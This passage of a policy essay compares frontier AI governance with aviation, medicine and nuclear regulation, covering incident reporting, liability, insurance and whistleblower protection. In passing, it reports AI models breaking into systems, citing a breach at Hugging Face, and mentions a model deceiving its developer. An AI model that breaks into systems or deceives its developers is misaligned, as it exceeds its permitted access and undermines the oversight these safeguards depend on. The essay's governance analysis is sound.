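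OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever done so. The Panalba experiment suggests that this committee, and the committees the White House accord calls for, will be more cautious if they have a stated duty to people other than shareholders.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, who would have no veto. This safeguard is only partly in place because the evaluators do not yet have full access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the stronger power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model within the EU.

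Without a veto, developers may comply only superficially. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Jonas Schuett's argument that they have a strong incentive to do so because pausing is so expensive.

### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

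In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for such near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots do not report to the FAA, the regulator that could punish them. NASA staff remove names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Airlines later began pooling flight recorder data.

Flying has become much safer since then. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that airlines in the United States had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, and attributes this to a system in which one operator's failure leads to mandatory changes for all of them.

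It is hard to say how much of the improvement in airline safety came from reporting, because airlines also got better engines, simulators and instruments that warn pilots of high ground. The FAA says the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as its safety work with the industry.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) gives more direct evidence by following individual American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their safety improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those in which it was easy to overlook. Reporting therefore helps most if someone has the job of finding the danger in events that look harmless.

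Safety data can also go unused. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in roughly the previous three years.

California now requires AI developers to report some incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. But most of the incidents California's law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, may not have to be reported unless the model also deceived its developer.

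*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on a proposal to improve the EU's reporting rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators, as aviation has done. An engineer could have immunity for reporting an honest mistake while her employer still paid for the damage.

### Liability and insurance

Liability can make a company careful without anyone inspecting its product, provided victims can win in court and the company can pay. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that the affected subsidiaries then released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic pollution, apparently because they spent less on prevention.

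Texas moved in the opposite direction by requiring oil and gas producers to have insurance or similar cover that would pay for environmental damage if they went bankrupt. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small producers caused less damage afterwards, and that much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. The two studies are good evidence that companies take more care when they cannot avoid paying for the damage they cause.

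As in the race models, liability gives a company too little reason to take precautions when the damage would be larger than it can pay for. An article in Lawfare applies this point to frontier developers. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed. A precaution that cut the chance of this disaster by one in 1,000 would be worth $10 billion to society but at most $1.75 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. If it cost $3 billion, liability alone would not give the company enough reason to pay for it.

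Nuclear operators in the United States share part of the financial risk of accidents. Each buys insurance, and all must contribute after a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives them a reason to watch one another, but the money would cover only a small part of an accident like Fukushima, which cost Japan well over $100 billion.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes making a developer pay extra after a small accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then still have the money to pay for the risk it took. This would suit an event like the Hugging Face breach, but the US Supreme Court has said that such punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and the actual loss from the breach was small. Courts would also have to estimate how close the disaster had been.

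Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about testing and safety measures also makes liability hard to prove, and they propose that developers keep fuller safety records. Another Lawfare article gives lawsuits an important but secondary role in controlling frontier AI, which seems right.

Developers already face ordinary lawsuits. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive will also treat software, including AI, as a product, so people it injures will not have to prove negligence. But insurance is becoming a weaker safeguard, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to business policies. A company without cover has no insurer to inspect it or lower its premiums for being careful.

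### Protection for people who object

Laws against retaliation let employees who are punished for giving a warning seek compensation or their jobs back, but the process can take years. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory, filed a complaint in 2017, and his case had not reached a hearing when he died in March 2024.

Money seems to affect whether employees speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Of the employees who were publicly named, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs changed. Many had some legal protection, so a right to sue evidently did not prevent retaliation.

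Those cases concerned fraud, but there is similar evidence on safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety after their states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Neither study measures how many accidents the warnings prevented.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected some AI employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or to a manager with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It would probably not cover someone who builds research infrastructure, as Zarkesh did at Anthropic, and a general complaint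 that a company moves too fast would not qualify.

In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its AI Act. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, does not appear to have passed. Neither measure gives employees part of the penalty a company pays, and many employees have valuable stock they could lose by reporting.

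### Are older industries a guide to AI?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI's builders don't need to reinvent safety, because the same organisational failures recur regardless of the technology, including constant rushing, suppression of bad news and blame for whoever was at the controls. Error budgets support this argument, since software companies have learned to delay launches of complex, constantly changing systems when these budgets gave them a reason to.

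In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies, which like AI companies gain from being first, do not race to the bottom. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expect all of these incentives to be weaker in AI, where buyers and regulators cannot easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

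These positions are compatible. If Askell and colleagues are right, the failures that Kroll and colleagues describe should be more common in AI than in medicine, because AI has fewer safeguards against them. Medicine also lacked these safeguards when Massengill sold its poisonous drug in 1937.

How far AI can borrow those safeguards depends on more specific differences:

| | Medicines | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
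|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests | Clinical trials with stated outcomes | Published airworthiness standards | No agreed pass mark for many dangers |
| Visible failure | Often hidden among ordinary illness | A crash is obvious | A breach may go unnoticed for months |
| Speed of change | A drug may stay the same for decades | New types are rare | New models every few months |
| Ease of recall | Slow but possible | Regulators can ground a fleet in a day | Quick on the developer's servers, almost impossible once others have the weights |
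| Scale of harm | Thousands of people or more | Usually hundreds of people | Disputed, possibly millions or more |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and aviation as models, but warns that rapid change keeps altering what must be tested before release, and that experts disagree more about what to measure than in those fields. The problem of rapid change may be easier to manage. Regulators do not require a full new trial of the flu vaccine each year when its strains change, because they already know how it is made. They could treat small updates to an AI model similarly. That would not help with a model that has new abilities, and experts would still disagree about what to measure.

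Drug failures can also stay hidden for years, which weakens the objection that AI failures are hard to see. Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck accepted that it caused heart attacks. AI developers can also record everything a model does on their own servers, while drug companies can't monitor their patients that closely. But developers have to read the records, and Anthropic took months to disclose some of its models' break-ins.

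Whether an AI model can be recalled depends mostly on who holds its weights. A developer can switch off or replace a model on its own servers faster than any airline could repair a fleet. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models spread cheaply once their weights are public, unlike nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex plants. Nearly all the safety work on an open model therefore has to come before release.

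AI differs most seriously from older industries in the scale of harm it could cause. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who draw on nuclear safety regulation are fairly optimistic that AI governance can build on it. But older industries acquired many of their safeguards after people died. In civil aviation, accidents have killed about 185,000 people, according to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that humanity does not survive. Whether AI could cause one is disputed. If it could, developers would have to learn from near misses, most of which California's reporting rule leaves out.
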